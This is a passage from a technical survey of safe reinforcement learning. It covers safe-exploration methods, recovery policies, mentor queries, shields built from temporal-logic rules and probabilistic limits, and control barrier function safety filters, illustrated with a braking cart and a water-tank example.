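Here s′ ranges over the states that action a can lead to, and Q(s, a) is the lowest reward the agent could receive if it acts as safely as possible afterwards.

The agent explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition, both with a hand-written backup policy and with one learned from 324 transitions recorded by a teacher. It explored less with the learned policy, which was less safe than it could have been and so made some actions look dangerous too early. The estimated safe set can be no larger than the region from which the backup policy can rescue the agent. The method also assumes that exploration begins in a safe state. Hans and colleagues tested it in only one simulation, with two variables and three actions, and left open how to estimate errors in the safety function.

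Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, instead defined safety by whether the agent could return to its starting state. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if, given what the agent believes about the environment, it could return with probability at least δ when recalled at a random moment. They didn't require certainty because there is nearly always a tiny chance that some sequence of events will break the system. The occasional brake failures in the grid caused the same problem.

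The agent must also have a single return plan that is likely to work. If it knows that a way back exists but not whether to go up or left, going out is unsafe. Once the definition of safety allows some risk, no list of permitted states and actions is enough, because safety depends on the whole policy, including how often the agent visits each state. An agent that repeats a step a hundred times, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each time, has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving.

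Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They calculated it as if the agent's average expectation were correct, subtracting a penalty for every move whose outcome is uncertain. Any policy that meets this condition is δ-safe, but the agent will also reject some safe policies.

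In one experiment, a simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars modeled from real terrain data. It could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. An ordinary exploration algorithm soon got stuck in one. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much each rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain. The ordinary explorer scored 3,214, while the safe explorer scored 7,680 with δ at 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90, and 35,975 at 0.70. The return requirement therefore helped the rover learn, though looser versions helped more. When Moldovan and Abbeel dropped the penalty for uncertainty and relied on the average expectation alone, the rover did as badly as the ordinary explorer, even with δ at 0.98.

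An agent that can return may still be unsafe, since it could break something before coming back. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a rover on the same part of Mars had to avoid dangerous ground and keep a way back, and it explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach. A rover that checked only for dangerous ground quickly reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. One that checked only for a way back was not restricted at all, because its model of the terrain treated every place as reachable. Requiring a way back also needlessly forbids harmless actions that can't be undone.

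### Learning to predict trouble

These methods are hard to apply to a robot that sees the world through a camera, because nobody can list its states or write down a belief about how each one leads to the next. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained a neural network to estimate the risk directly:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the state violates a safety rule and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over what may happen next. The factor γ_risk, at most 1, gives less weight to later violations. If the estimated risk of a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a second policy, trained to bring the risk back down, takes over. This *recovery policy* serves the same purpose as the backup policy of Hans and colleagues.

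The network learns what leads to a violation from examples of violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues caused violations on purpose to collect these examples before the agent's main training began, for instance by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. Their results were much worse when they didn't train the network on these examples first. Causing violations deliberately is acceptable if the robot bumps into a plastic block, but not if the overseer wouldn't accept the event even once. The examples would then have to come from a simulator or from accidents that had already happened.

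Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the number of successes per violation. Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times better on a surgical robot that had to avoid printed obstacles. It caused fewer violations than the other methods but did not eliminate them. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. They found this encouraging because the system could call a human instead of switching to the recovery policy. But a human can help only if called while the state is still recoverable.

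In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) had the agent learn a model of its environment from experience, then practise on imagined runs of ten steps that started from states it had actually visited. An engineer specifies which states are violations but doesn't need to know which states are unrecoverable. Any imagined violation brings a large penalty. Many of the violations happen only in the model, which greatly weakens the usual objection to penalties, that the agent must cause a catastrophe to learn from one.

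Their theory assumes that there is a number of steps, H*, within which every unrecoverable state leads to a violation. For the cart this is the time it takes to stop, which is 2 seconds at 4 m/s. The penalty must be large enough to make any route to a violation worse than the poorest safe behaviour. If the agent receives −C at every step after a violation, the condition is

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

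where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards for one step, and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H* is 10 steps, but about 150 if it is 500. Slow disasters therefore require enormous penalties. They also require long predictions, and a model's errors build up as it feeds its own predictions back in.

Thomas and colleagues also proved a safety guarantee for imperfect models. The model must predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent must judge each action by its worst predicted outcome. If some action scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring safe behaviour, the action the agent chooses is safe. In unfamiliar places, the predicted set may have to be so large that no action meets this condition, and the guarantee does not apply. In their experiments, the agents used the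 average prediction of several neural networks instead of the worst outcome, because the worst case made them too cautious to explore.

Thomas and colleagues tested four simulated robots. Three had to run without falling over, and one had to run without its head touching the ground. The agents did as well as or better than earlier methods that learn no model, with a fraction of the violations, though still not zero. One of those methods was Recovery RL, for which Thomas and colleagues chose a γ_risk of 0.5 or 0.6 and a threshold between 0.2 and 0.4. With those settings, a violation that is certain to happen in four steps has a risk estimate of at most 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, which is below the threshold, so the recovery policy does not take over. A cart moving at 4 m/s needs four steps to stop if the blocker checks it twice a second.

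### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar states

All these estimates are least reliable in situations the agent has not seen. Plaut and colleagues studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, in which case the mentor shows it the action the mentor would take. The payoff of each step is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. Even with a payoff of 0.999 at every step, an agent has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand steps and a less than 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving ten thousand.

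The agent never sees these payoffs. People can observe whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was, so Plaut and colleagues let the agent learn only from the mentor's answers. It needs some way to apply an answer to situations it has not asked about. Their assumption, *local generalization*, is that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

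|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ is the payoff, and π(x) and π(x′) are the mentor's actions in situations x and x′. The left side is the payoff the agent loses by taking the mentor's action for x′ when it is in x. This loss is at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant the agent does not need to know.

Whether this assumption holds can depend on how much margin the mentor leaves. In the cart example, with a speed of 4 m/s and a check every half second, suppose the catastrophe is the moment the cart becomes lost. Coasting for one step uses up 2 metres and stopping takes 4, so the cart can coast safely from 6 metres but not from any closer. If the mentor coasts until the last possible moment, an agent at 5.99 metres that copies the mentor's action at 6 metres will lose the cart. The same happens however little closer than 6 metres the agent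 is, so no constant L works. If the mentor starts braking at 7 metres, an agent just inside that distance can wrongly copy the mentor's coasting and still have room to stop.

Local generalization does not by itself overturn the negative result from the first section, so the agent can safely ask less often only if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Even with a simple rule such as "brake when closer than d metres", where d is unknown, an adversary who chooses every situation can keep placing the cart in the range where the learner is still unsure about d, and so force mistakes indefinitely. For rules like this, Plaut and colleagues also assume that the situations come from probability distributions that are not too concentrated on any small region. Under this assumption, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps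 on which it asks both shrink towards zero as the run gets longer.

Unlike Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, this agent doesn't need to start with probabilities for every way the environment might be, but it is only as safe as its mentor. The guarantee also compares the agent with the mentor only in the situations the agent reaches. If the agent coasts into an unrecoverable state, the mentor could do no better from there, so the mistake won't count against the agent unless the payoff for coasting already reflects it. The 2025 follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues addresses environments where an action can permanently change what is possible later.

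## Shields computed from a model and a written rule

The calculation that found the cart's safe set also works for rules more complicated than "never enter this state". A shield is a blocker that engineers compute before the agent takes its first action, using a written rule that defines what counts as a catastrophe and a model of how the environment can behave. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to add a shield to a learning agent. Nobody has to watch the agent or label examples, so the shield can stop a catastrophe without an earlier example of one.

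### The rule and the model

Engineers write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for describing how events unfold over time. It adds a few operators to ordinary true-or-false statements, including G for "always" and X for "at the next step". For example, G(level < 100) means that a tank's level stays below 100 at every step.

Shields enforce *safety rules*, which require that something bad never happens. Any violation of such a rule occurs by some definite step, and nothing afterward can undo it. "The tank never overflows" is a safety rule, but "the robot eventually reaches its goal" is not, because the robot could always still get there later. A safety rule can also depend on the past. In one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues used, a robot could step onto a bomb but could not stay there for more than two steps in a row. A list of forbidden squares cannot express that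 rule, because the bomb's square is forbidden only after the robot has spent two steps in a row on it.

A standard procedure translates the rule into an *automaton*, a small machine that follows the run step by step and stores only the information needed to check the rule. In the bomb example, it counts how many steps the robot has been at the bomb. If the run breaks the rule, the automaton enters an error state.

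The engineers' model of the environment is called an *abstraction*. It replaces the detailed state with a coarse label and specifies how the labels can change after each action. Every run the real environment can produce must also be possible in the abstraction, but the abstraction may include runs that never happen in reality. It can leave out probabilities and anything irrelevant to safety. For a simulated car circling a block, the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. In each step, the car moved 3 pixels and could turn by 7.5 degrees, so even when heading straight at a wall, it could turn parallel to it within about 23 pixels.

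### A game against the environment

The rule and the abstraction define a game. At each step the environment produces a label that the abstraction permits, and the agent then chooses an action. The agent loses if the run ever breaks the rule. To find where the agent is safe, the calculation treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst label.

The *winning region* is the safe set of this game, in which each state includes the automaton's memory. The shield allows an action if the action is certain to keep the game inside this region.

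Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to learn which water levels use the least heating energy. Nobody tells it how energy use depends on the level, and the shield does not need to know. The tank holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or not. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The part of the rule that covers opening is

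G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

In words, if the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must stay open for the two steps after that.

The abstraction counts any level above 99 as too high. If the agent opens the valve at level L, it cannot close it again for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out, so the level rises by 3 × 2 = 6. The agent can therefore open the valve safely only if

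L + 6 ≤ 99, which means L ≤ 93.

The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. Similarly, it forbids closing the valve when the level is below 4, because a valve that has just closed must stay closed for three seconds. Up to 3 litres can flow out in that time, and the level must not fall below 1.

The limit on opening applies only when the valve is closed. Suppose the level is 95 and the valve has been open for three seconds. Leaving it open for another second brings the level to 97 at most, and the agent can still close the valve then, so the shield allows it. If the valve were closed at 95, the shield would forbid opening it. The shield can treat these cases differently because each game state includes the valve's recent history. The game has 602 states, which matches 100 water levels times six valve histories, plus one state for failure and one for an environment that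 has contradicted the model. Computing the shield took less than a second.

### Listing the allowed actions or correcting the choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions at each step, and the agent picks one. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the agent has chosen, passing it on if it is safe and replacing it if it is not. Later work often calls these pre-shields and post-shields.

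A preemptive shield requires a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. A post-posed shield can protect an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank actions, so that the shield could execute the highest-ranked safe one. What the agent learns depends on how it is credited for an action it did not choose, which a later section covers.

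Learning algorithms that are guaranteed to find the best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process keep that guarantee under either kind of shield, because the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process. The agent must be able to observe the shield's memory for this to hold. If it saw only the water level, "open" would sometimes work at 95 litres and sometimes not, for no reason the agent could see.

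### What the proofs require

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that these shields have two properties, *correctness* and *minimal interference*. Correctness means that no run breaks the rule, whatever the agent does, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. Minimal interference means that the shield forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything seen so far, taking that action creates a chance of breaking the rule that no later action can remove.

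If the abstraction leaves out something the environment can do, the shield can be unsafe. For example, if the real inlet could deliver 3 litres per second, an agent that opened the valve at level 93 could overfill the tank. If the abstraction is too broad, the shield blocks actions that are safe. If the inlet never delivered more than 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 96 would be safe, but the shield would still forbid it.

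A shield built exactly this way would allow every action after the first observation that contradicted the model. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the construction counts any state in which the environment has contradicted the model as a win for the agent. Every action from such a state keeps the agent in the winning region. Engineers would need to add an alarm or an emergency procedure for this case.

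The proofs also don't cover dangers that the rule leaves out. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent controls a submarine that must collect divers, surface for oxygen, and avoid or destroy various objects. The rule covered only when the submarine had to surface and when it was not allowed to. The shield enforced this rule perfectly but did not protect against collisions. It also took its inputs, such as the oxygen level, directly from the game's simulator, whereas the agent saw only the screen. A real submarine would need a reliable sensor for each input.

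Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in two grid worlds, the car simulation, *Seaquest* and the water tank. They report that shielded agents never broke the rules and earned at least as much reward as unshielded ones. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The grid-world and car shields each took no more than 2 seconds to compute.

### Why a small chance of disaster causes trouble

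The shields described so far are *absolute*, meaning they allow no chance of disaster. In a random environment, such a shield may block most of what the agent could usefully do, just as the earlier calculation kept the cart with unreliable brakes from ever starting.

Engineers can instead set a limit on the probability of disaster. The usual method uses two quantities. V(s) is the lowest probability of disaster that any policy can achieve from state s. Q(s, a) is the probability of disaster if the agent takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. A *δ-shield* allows the action if

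δ × Q(s, a) ≤ V(s)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take an action that is up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, it may take only the safest.

This relaxes nothing if the agent has a completely safe option, because V(s) is then 0 and the condition holds only for actions with no risk. The cart can avoid all risk by standing still, so a δ-shield would still never let it start. Heck, Macák and colleagues found the same in all their test problems in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (May 2026), so they also tested an *additive* version, which allows a fixed margin above the lowest risk.

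Neither version limits the total risk, because both check each action separately. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the agent chooses twice between a harmless action and one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, then faces a final 10 per cent risk that it cannot avoid. The total probability of disaster must not exceed 20 per cent. If the agent takes one risky action, the total is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, which is within the limit. If it takes both, the total is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent. At each choice, the risky action has Q = 0.19 and the state has V = 0.1. Because these values are the same both times, a δ-shield either allows both risky actions or blocks both. To allow one but not both, a shield would have to track whether the agent had already taken a risk.

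Some shields use a fixed limit on each action's risk instead, and the same problem occurs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) gives an example of a shield that allows an action if the chance of disaster within 15 steps is at most 5 per cent, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield would allow a 5 per cent risk again at every step, so an agent that kept taking it would almost certainly meet disaster eventually.

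### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

When the rule allows no risk, the absolute shield of Alshiekh and colleagues is both safe and *maximally permissive*: it prevents every disaster and never interferes with an agent whose behaviour is already safe. Heck and colleagues used a five-state example to prove that this combination is impossible in general when the allowed probability of disaster is strictly between 0 and 1.

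A fair coin flip sends the agent to state A or state B. Each state offers a safe action and a risky action that leads straight to disaster, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 0.5. Consider these three agents:

| Agent | Action in A | Action in B | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | risky | safe | 0.5 |
| Second | safe | risky | 0.5 |
| Third | risky | risky | 1 |

The first two agents are within the limit, so a maximally permissive shield must not interfere with them. It must therefore allow the risky action in A, because the agent there might be the first one, and in B, because the agent there might be the second. But then it also allows everything the third agent does.

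A limit on probability concerns all the ways a run could go, but a shield observes only one of them. When the agent reaches A, the shield cannot tell from the run so far what the agent would have done in B. More computing power or a better model would not solve this problem, and Heck and colleagues already assume the model is exact.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shield that every safe policy can satisfy. This is consistent with the result above because their shield requires extra information from the agent. At each step, the agent must divide its remaining *violation budget*, the probability of disaster it is still allowed, among the possible next states. The average budget, weighted by the probability of each state, cannot exceed the current one. In the coin example, the agent starts with 0.5. Before the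 flip, it can assign a budget of 1 to A and 0 to B, which lets it take the risky action in A only, or it can do the opposite. It cannot assign 1 to both. Because the agent commits to a division before the flip, the shield does not have to guess it.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Without such commitments, a shield needs an assumption about the paths the agent did not take. Heck and colleagues built an *optimistic* shield, which calculates as if the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. At each step it adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far compared with the safest behaviour, weighting each amount by the probability of reaching the point where the agent took that risk. If the total would exceed the allowed margin, the shield restricts the agent to the safest actions.

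In the coin example the margin is 0.5. The agent reaches A with probability 0.5, and the risky action there adds a risk of 1, so the total is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the shield allows the action. The total is the same in B, so the shield allows the risky action there too. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe agent, but it also lets the third agent reach disaster every time. It guarantees only that the choices seen on any single path could have come from a safe agent.

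The *pessimistic* shield calculates as if the agent would have been as dangerous as possible on every other path. It blocks the risky action in both A and B, which keeps the first two agents safe but interferes with them unnecessarily. This shield does guarantee that the agent stays within the limit, but in the experiments it was overly conservative, permitting the same actions as the absolute shield.

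A *saturated* shield also guarantees the limit, but making it any more permissive would break that guarantee. In the coin example, one saturated shield allows the risky action only in A and another allows it only in B. Others allow it with probability up to p in A and up to 1 − p in B, for a total risk of at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. None of these shields is best for every agent, so the engineers' choice determines which safe agents the shield interferes with. Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one exactly.

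The procedure builds the shield gradually, starting with the absolute shield and going through a log of the agent's choices, each recorded with everything that led up to it. It adds a choice to the allowed set only if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. The order matters because allowing one choice early may rule out a more useful one later.

The same procedure can run while the agent learns. The shield blocks a new choice the first time the agent makes it and may allow it from the next episode on, but cannot safely allow it within the same episode. In the coin example, an agent that reached A or B would immediately gain permission to take the risky action there, so the third agent could again cause disaster every time.

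Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a power-management problem in which a battery may run out, and two versions of a drone delivery task. The table shows some results for agents that maximise reward and ignore safety. Each entry gives the share of actions the shield allowed, followed by the probability of disaster.

| Task and limit | No shield | Absolute shield | Additive δ-shield | Built while running | Built from a log |
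|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 0.05 | 100%, 0.479 | 77%, 0 | 100%, 0.479 | 84%, 0.047 | 85%, 0.050 |
| Smaller drone task, 0.2 | 100%, 0.240 | 21%, 0 | 100%, 0.240 | 54%, 0.160 | 66%, 0.200 |
| Larger drone task, 0.2 | 100%, 0.912 | 16%, 0 | 92%, 0.139 | 73%, 0.197 | 74%, 0.200 |

In the first two rows, the additive δ-shield had no effect and the agent exceeded the limit. In the third row, it was more permissive than the other shields and the agent still stayed within the limit, though the shield's definition did not guarantee this. The optimistic shield was no better than the additive δ-shield on these tasks.

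The shields built from the agent's own choices met the limit in every case, but they need a lot of data because they learn which actions to allow separately for each history. For an agent that moved at random in the smaller drone task, they allowed no more actions than the absolute shield, probably because the agent rarely repeated the same history. At a limit of 0.2, a version that ignored the history allowed 81 per cent of actions in this case, compared with 72 per cent for the absolute shield, and still met the limit. In other tasks, ignoring the history often made the shield much stricter.

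### When nobody knows the probabilities

Heck and colleagues' shields require the exact probability of every outcome, which engineers rarely have. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that shields built by estimating these probabilities from data and treating the estimates as correct often broke the safety limit with small and moderate amounts of data.

Their own method gives each probability a range instead of a single value, with the ranges chosen so that, with high confidence, they all contain the true values. The shield then guarantees that the limit holds even for the worst combination of probabilities within the ranges. The ranges are wide when there is little data, which makes the shield strict. As data accumulates, they shrink and the shield allows more actions.

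Data alone cannot show that an outcome is impossible. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible transitions and the engineers want 95 per cent confidence in all the ranges together, so each may be wrong with probability 0.00005. If they try an action 1,000 times and never see a disaster, the upper end of the range for that disaster's probability is still about 1 per cent, and after 20,000 tries without one it is about 0.05 per cent. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume that engineers know which transitions can occur, or at least know the smallest probability that any possible transition has. Both assumptions are hard to check for a rare disaster, and the method can miss a disaster that is rarer than the assumed minimum.

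Their method also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each from a simulator. An agent without a simulator would have to cause the disasters that the shield is supposed to prevent. Their shields met the required limits in the experiments, but each estimate of the probability of safe behaviour came from only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to detect a small shortfall. In a slippery version of *Pacman*, they couldn't build a shield from the smallest samples because no policy was safe under every probability in the ranges.

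A fixed record of past behaviour could replace the simulator. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from data that an earlier policy collected, and the agent then learns from the same data without acting in the world. They also use ranges, whose half-width is

√(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

where N is the number of times the data contains the action in that state and δ is the probability that the range is wrong. They allow a 10 per cent chance that any range in the whole model is wrong. If there are 1,000 transitions, δ is 0.0001, and the range extends 22 percentage points either side of the estimate after 100 samples, 7 points after 1,000, and 2 points after 10,000. The shield allows an action only if, even in the worst case, the agent can still reach its target without entering an unsafe state, with a probability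 above a set threshold.

Galesloot and colleagues assume that engineers know which states are unsafe and which transitions can occur. Their shield also does not account for risks the agent has already taken, so, like a δ-shield, it does not limit the risk of a whole run.

Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times. The shields helped most when there was little data. In a *Pacman* maze, the average of the worst 10 runs with a shield was better than the average of all runs without one, for every amount of data tested. In *Frozen Lake*, where the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, shielded agents with little data learned to avoid both the holes and the goal.

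### When the rule changes

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, so the rule about where it may not go keeps growing. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents shields for this situation. Computing a shield in advance for every combination of obstacles is impractical, since 20 possible obstacles have over a million combinations. Computing a new one from scratch each time the robot finds an obstacle takes too long.

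Corsi and colleagues compute one shield for each possible obstacle in advance and combine them when needed. The combined shield allows an action only if every relevant shield allows it, so the robot could enter a state where one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The procedure therefore deletes states where the relevant shields have no allowed action in common, using the same repeated passes that find a safe set. This takes less computation here because the separate shields have already removed most of the unsafe states.

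The robot also has to stay safe until the new shield is ready. The current shield treats everything beyond the robot's sensors as dangerous, so it keeps the robot within the area it can see. The robot uses this shield until a new one covers its position. Preparing the separate shields took a few minutes, and combining them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step. Recomputing from scratch was up to 5 times slower. The method assumes that obstacles don't move and that engineers know how the robot responds to its controls, so it can handle changes to the rule but not changes to the robot, such as worn brakes.

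### How large the solved problems are

The largest problem that Heck and colleagues test has about 87,000 states. The largest that Galesloot and colleagues test is *Pacman* in a 7 by 7 maze with two ghosts. The agent and each ghost can be in any of 49 positions, which gives 49³ = 117,649 states. A third ghost would bring the total to almost 5.8 million.

These counts refer to the model used to compute the shield, so the agent's environment can be much larger if most of it doesn't affect safety. The *Seaquest* agent learned from screen images, but its shield needed only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. Finding such a small model takes skill, and the model must still include everything that could cause a violation.

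Pranger and Könighofer attribute the limited use of shields to this modelling work and to a lack of convenient software. Their tool, TempestPy, computes shields from a model and connects them to the Python software that most reinforcement learning researchers use. It can generate the model automatically for a collection of small grid worlds. For other environments, an engineer still has to write the model in a specialised language and write a function that converts each observation into a state of the model. If that function returns the wrong state, the shield will apply its rule to a situation the agent is not in.

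## Safety filters for continuous control

A shield can check every action when there are only a few, such as opening or closing a water valve, but it can't check every possible steering angle and acceleration that a car's controller might output. Because these values vary continuously, though, a blocker can replace an unsafe action with a slightly different one. A safety filter determines which actions are safe in the present state and executes the one closest to the agent's proposal. If the proposal is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. Engineers call this *minimal intervention*.

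Filters differ mainly in how they decide which actions are safe. The cart rolling towards a ledge shows how much their answers can vary.

### A limit on how fast the margin shrinks

A *control barrier function*, written h, gives every state a number, and the safe states are those where h is at least 0. For the cart, h can be the distance that would remain if it braked to a stop:

h = x − v²/(2a)

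As before, x is the distance to the ledge, v is the speed, and a is the brakes' maximum deceleration. If h is 0, full braking stops the cart right at the edge. If h is negative, the cart goes over the edge even with full braking.

The filter does not wait for h to reach 0. It limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h is changing, and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The condition allows a large margin to shrink quickly and a small one to shrink only slowly, and it prevents a margin of 0 from shrinking. If h starts at a positive value h₀ and the condition always holds, h never falls below h₀e^(−αt), which never reaches 0.

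At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem. Among all actions u, it finds the one that minimises

(u − u_proposed)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For most vehicles and robots, dh/dt changes linearly with the action, so this problem is a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly.

Suppose the cart is 6 metres from the ledge at 4 m/s, its brakes can manage 2 m/s², and α is 1. It needs 4 metres to stop, so h is 2. Let u be its acceleration. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so

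dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u = −4 − 2u

The condition is −4 − 2u ≥ −2, which means u ≤ −1. If the agent proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², the filter makes the cart brake at 1 m/s² instead. If the agent proposes to brake at 1.5 m/s², the filter does not change the action.

The same algebra gives the limit for any state in which the cart is moving:

u ≤ −a(1 − αh/v)

When h is at least 0, the right side is never below −a, so full braking always satisfies the condition and the filter always has an action to execute. When h is negative, the condition requires harder braking than the cart can produce.

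The basic idea dates from the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that a system stays inside a set if h does not fall at the set's boundary. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces how later researchers turned this into a rule for choosing actions. Some required that h never fall anywhere in the set. For the cart, that would mean full braking whenever it was moving, even a kilometre from the ledge. Letting h fall at a limited rate removes this restriction.

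Ames and colleagues state, as a theorem, that any controller that always satisfies the condition keeps the system in the safe set, provided that h is smooth, its slope is not zero at the boundary, and the controller's output does not jump. The condition is also the weakest possible in the sense that if any controller whose output does not jump can keep the system inside a closed and bounded safe set, then h satisfies the condition for some choice of the function that limits its fall. But a particular choice, such as α = 1, can still forbid safe actions, since the cart in the example could coast for another half second and still stop in time.

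### The choice of α and the time between checks

A larger α lets the agent get closer to the edge before the filter intervenes. When the cart is 6 metres from the edge and moving toward it at 4 m/s, the filter requires braking at 1.5 m/s² or more if α is 0.5, allows coasting if α is 2, and allows acceleration of up to 2 m/s² if α is 4. In theory the cart is safe in every case, because the filter will brake harder as the margin shrinks.

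The theory assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously, but a real filter runs at intervals. Suppose the filter checks the cart twice a second and α is 4. The filter allows the agent's proposal of +1 m/s², and half a second later the cart is 3.9 metres from the ledge and moving at 4.5 m/s. It needs 5.1 metres to stop, so it will go over the ledge. With α at 1, the cart would have been 4.1 metres away and moving at 3.5 m/s, and it could have stopped in 3.1 metres.

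A small α does not fully solve the problem. If the cart is standing still 0.2 metres from the ledge, h is not changing at that instant, so the condition permits any acceleration. At 2 m/s², the cart travels 0.25 metres before the next check and goes over. Engineers can avoid this by applying the condition to the change in h over a whole step instead of its rate of change at one instant.

An inaccurate model also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the brakes have worn and slow the cart at only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. With 5 metres left and a speed of 4 m/s, the filter calculates a margin of 1 metre, but the cart needs 5.3 metres to stop. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to systems whose behaviour departs from the model. The barrier condition pushes a system back towards the safe set if noise or a modelling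 error carries it out. This fails if the machine lacks the power to return, as when a cart is already moving too fast for its brakes.

### Where barrier functions come from

The cart's function is easy to write because braking is the obvious escape. Ames and colleagues describe a general version of this construction. Engineers choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and a measure of how far the system is from breaking a rule. The barrier function is the lowest value this measure would reach if the manoeuvre started now. For the cart, using full braking and the distance to the ledge gives exactly x − v²/(2a). Under mild mathematical conditions, the resulting filter always permits the manoeuvre, so every state in the safe set has a permitted action even when brakes or motors are limited.

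There may be no formula for the outcome of a complicated machine's manoeuvre. A computer can simulate it, but the filter also needs to know how the outcome changes with each state variable, which takes more and more computation as variables are added. For systems described by polynomials, engineers can instead use a computer to search for a polynomial h. Researchers have found functions for lane keeping and cruise control this way.

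Simpler choices can go wrong. If h is just the distance x, then dh/dt is −v whatever the acceleration, so the condition does not tell the filter how hard to brake. An *exponential* barrier function handles this by limiting the second rate of change as well. One version for the cart requires

u ≤ x − 2v

With 5 metres left and the cart moving at 4 m/s, the exponential method requires braking at 3 m/s². The brakes can provide only 2 m/s², so no available action meets the requirement, although full braking would stop the cart with a metre to spare. The method guarantees safety only if the machine can act as strongly as the formula requires.

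Turning a task's safety rule into a barrier function can take some ingenuity. A robot walking on stepping stones must land its foot on the next stone, or it falls. That rule applies only at the end of the step, whereas a barrier function applies at every moment. Ames and colleagues describe a solution that keeps the moving foot inside one circle and outside another, drawn so that any path between them ends on the stone. In simulation, the robot walked across stones with varying gaps.

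The optimisation can include goals as well as safety rules. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) combined the two for automotive uses such as keeping a set speed. If the two conflict, the program may relax the goals but not the safety condition.

Enforcing several safety rules at once is harder because there may be no action that satisfies all of them, even if each rule alone permits some. For example, the cart might have to brake for the ledge and also avoid braking so hard that a vehicle behind hits it. Corsi and colleagues encountered this problem when they combined shields, and they removed the states that caused it in advance. Merging several barrier functions into one does not solve the problem in general, because the merged function can shrink the safe set and still leave the filter without a permitted action.

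The filter's calculation must also finish on time. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, note that a numerical solver may miss its deadline or make rounding errors, and that engineers would have to certify it for every flight condition before using it in an aircraft. A formula can replace the solver when there are one or two safety conditions, and Mestres and colleagues derived formulas for any number. They divide the states into regions according to which conditions are limiting the action, and each region has its own formula. The number of possible regions doubles with each extra condition, so their filter doesn't search through them all. It keeps using one formula until a simple test shows that the system has left the region, and only then runs the solver again. They assume that a permitted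 action always exists.

### Planning a way out at every step

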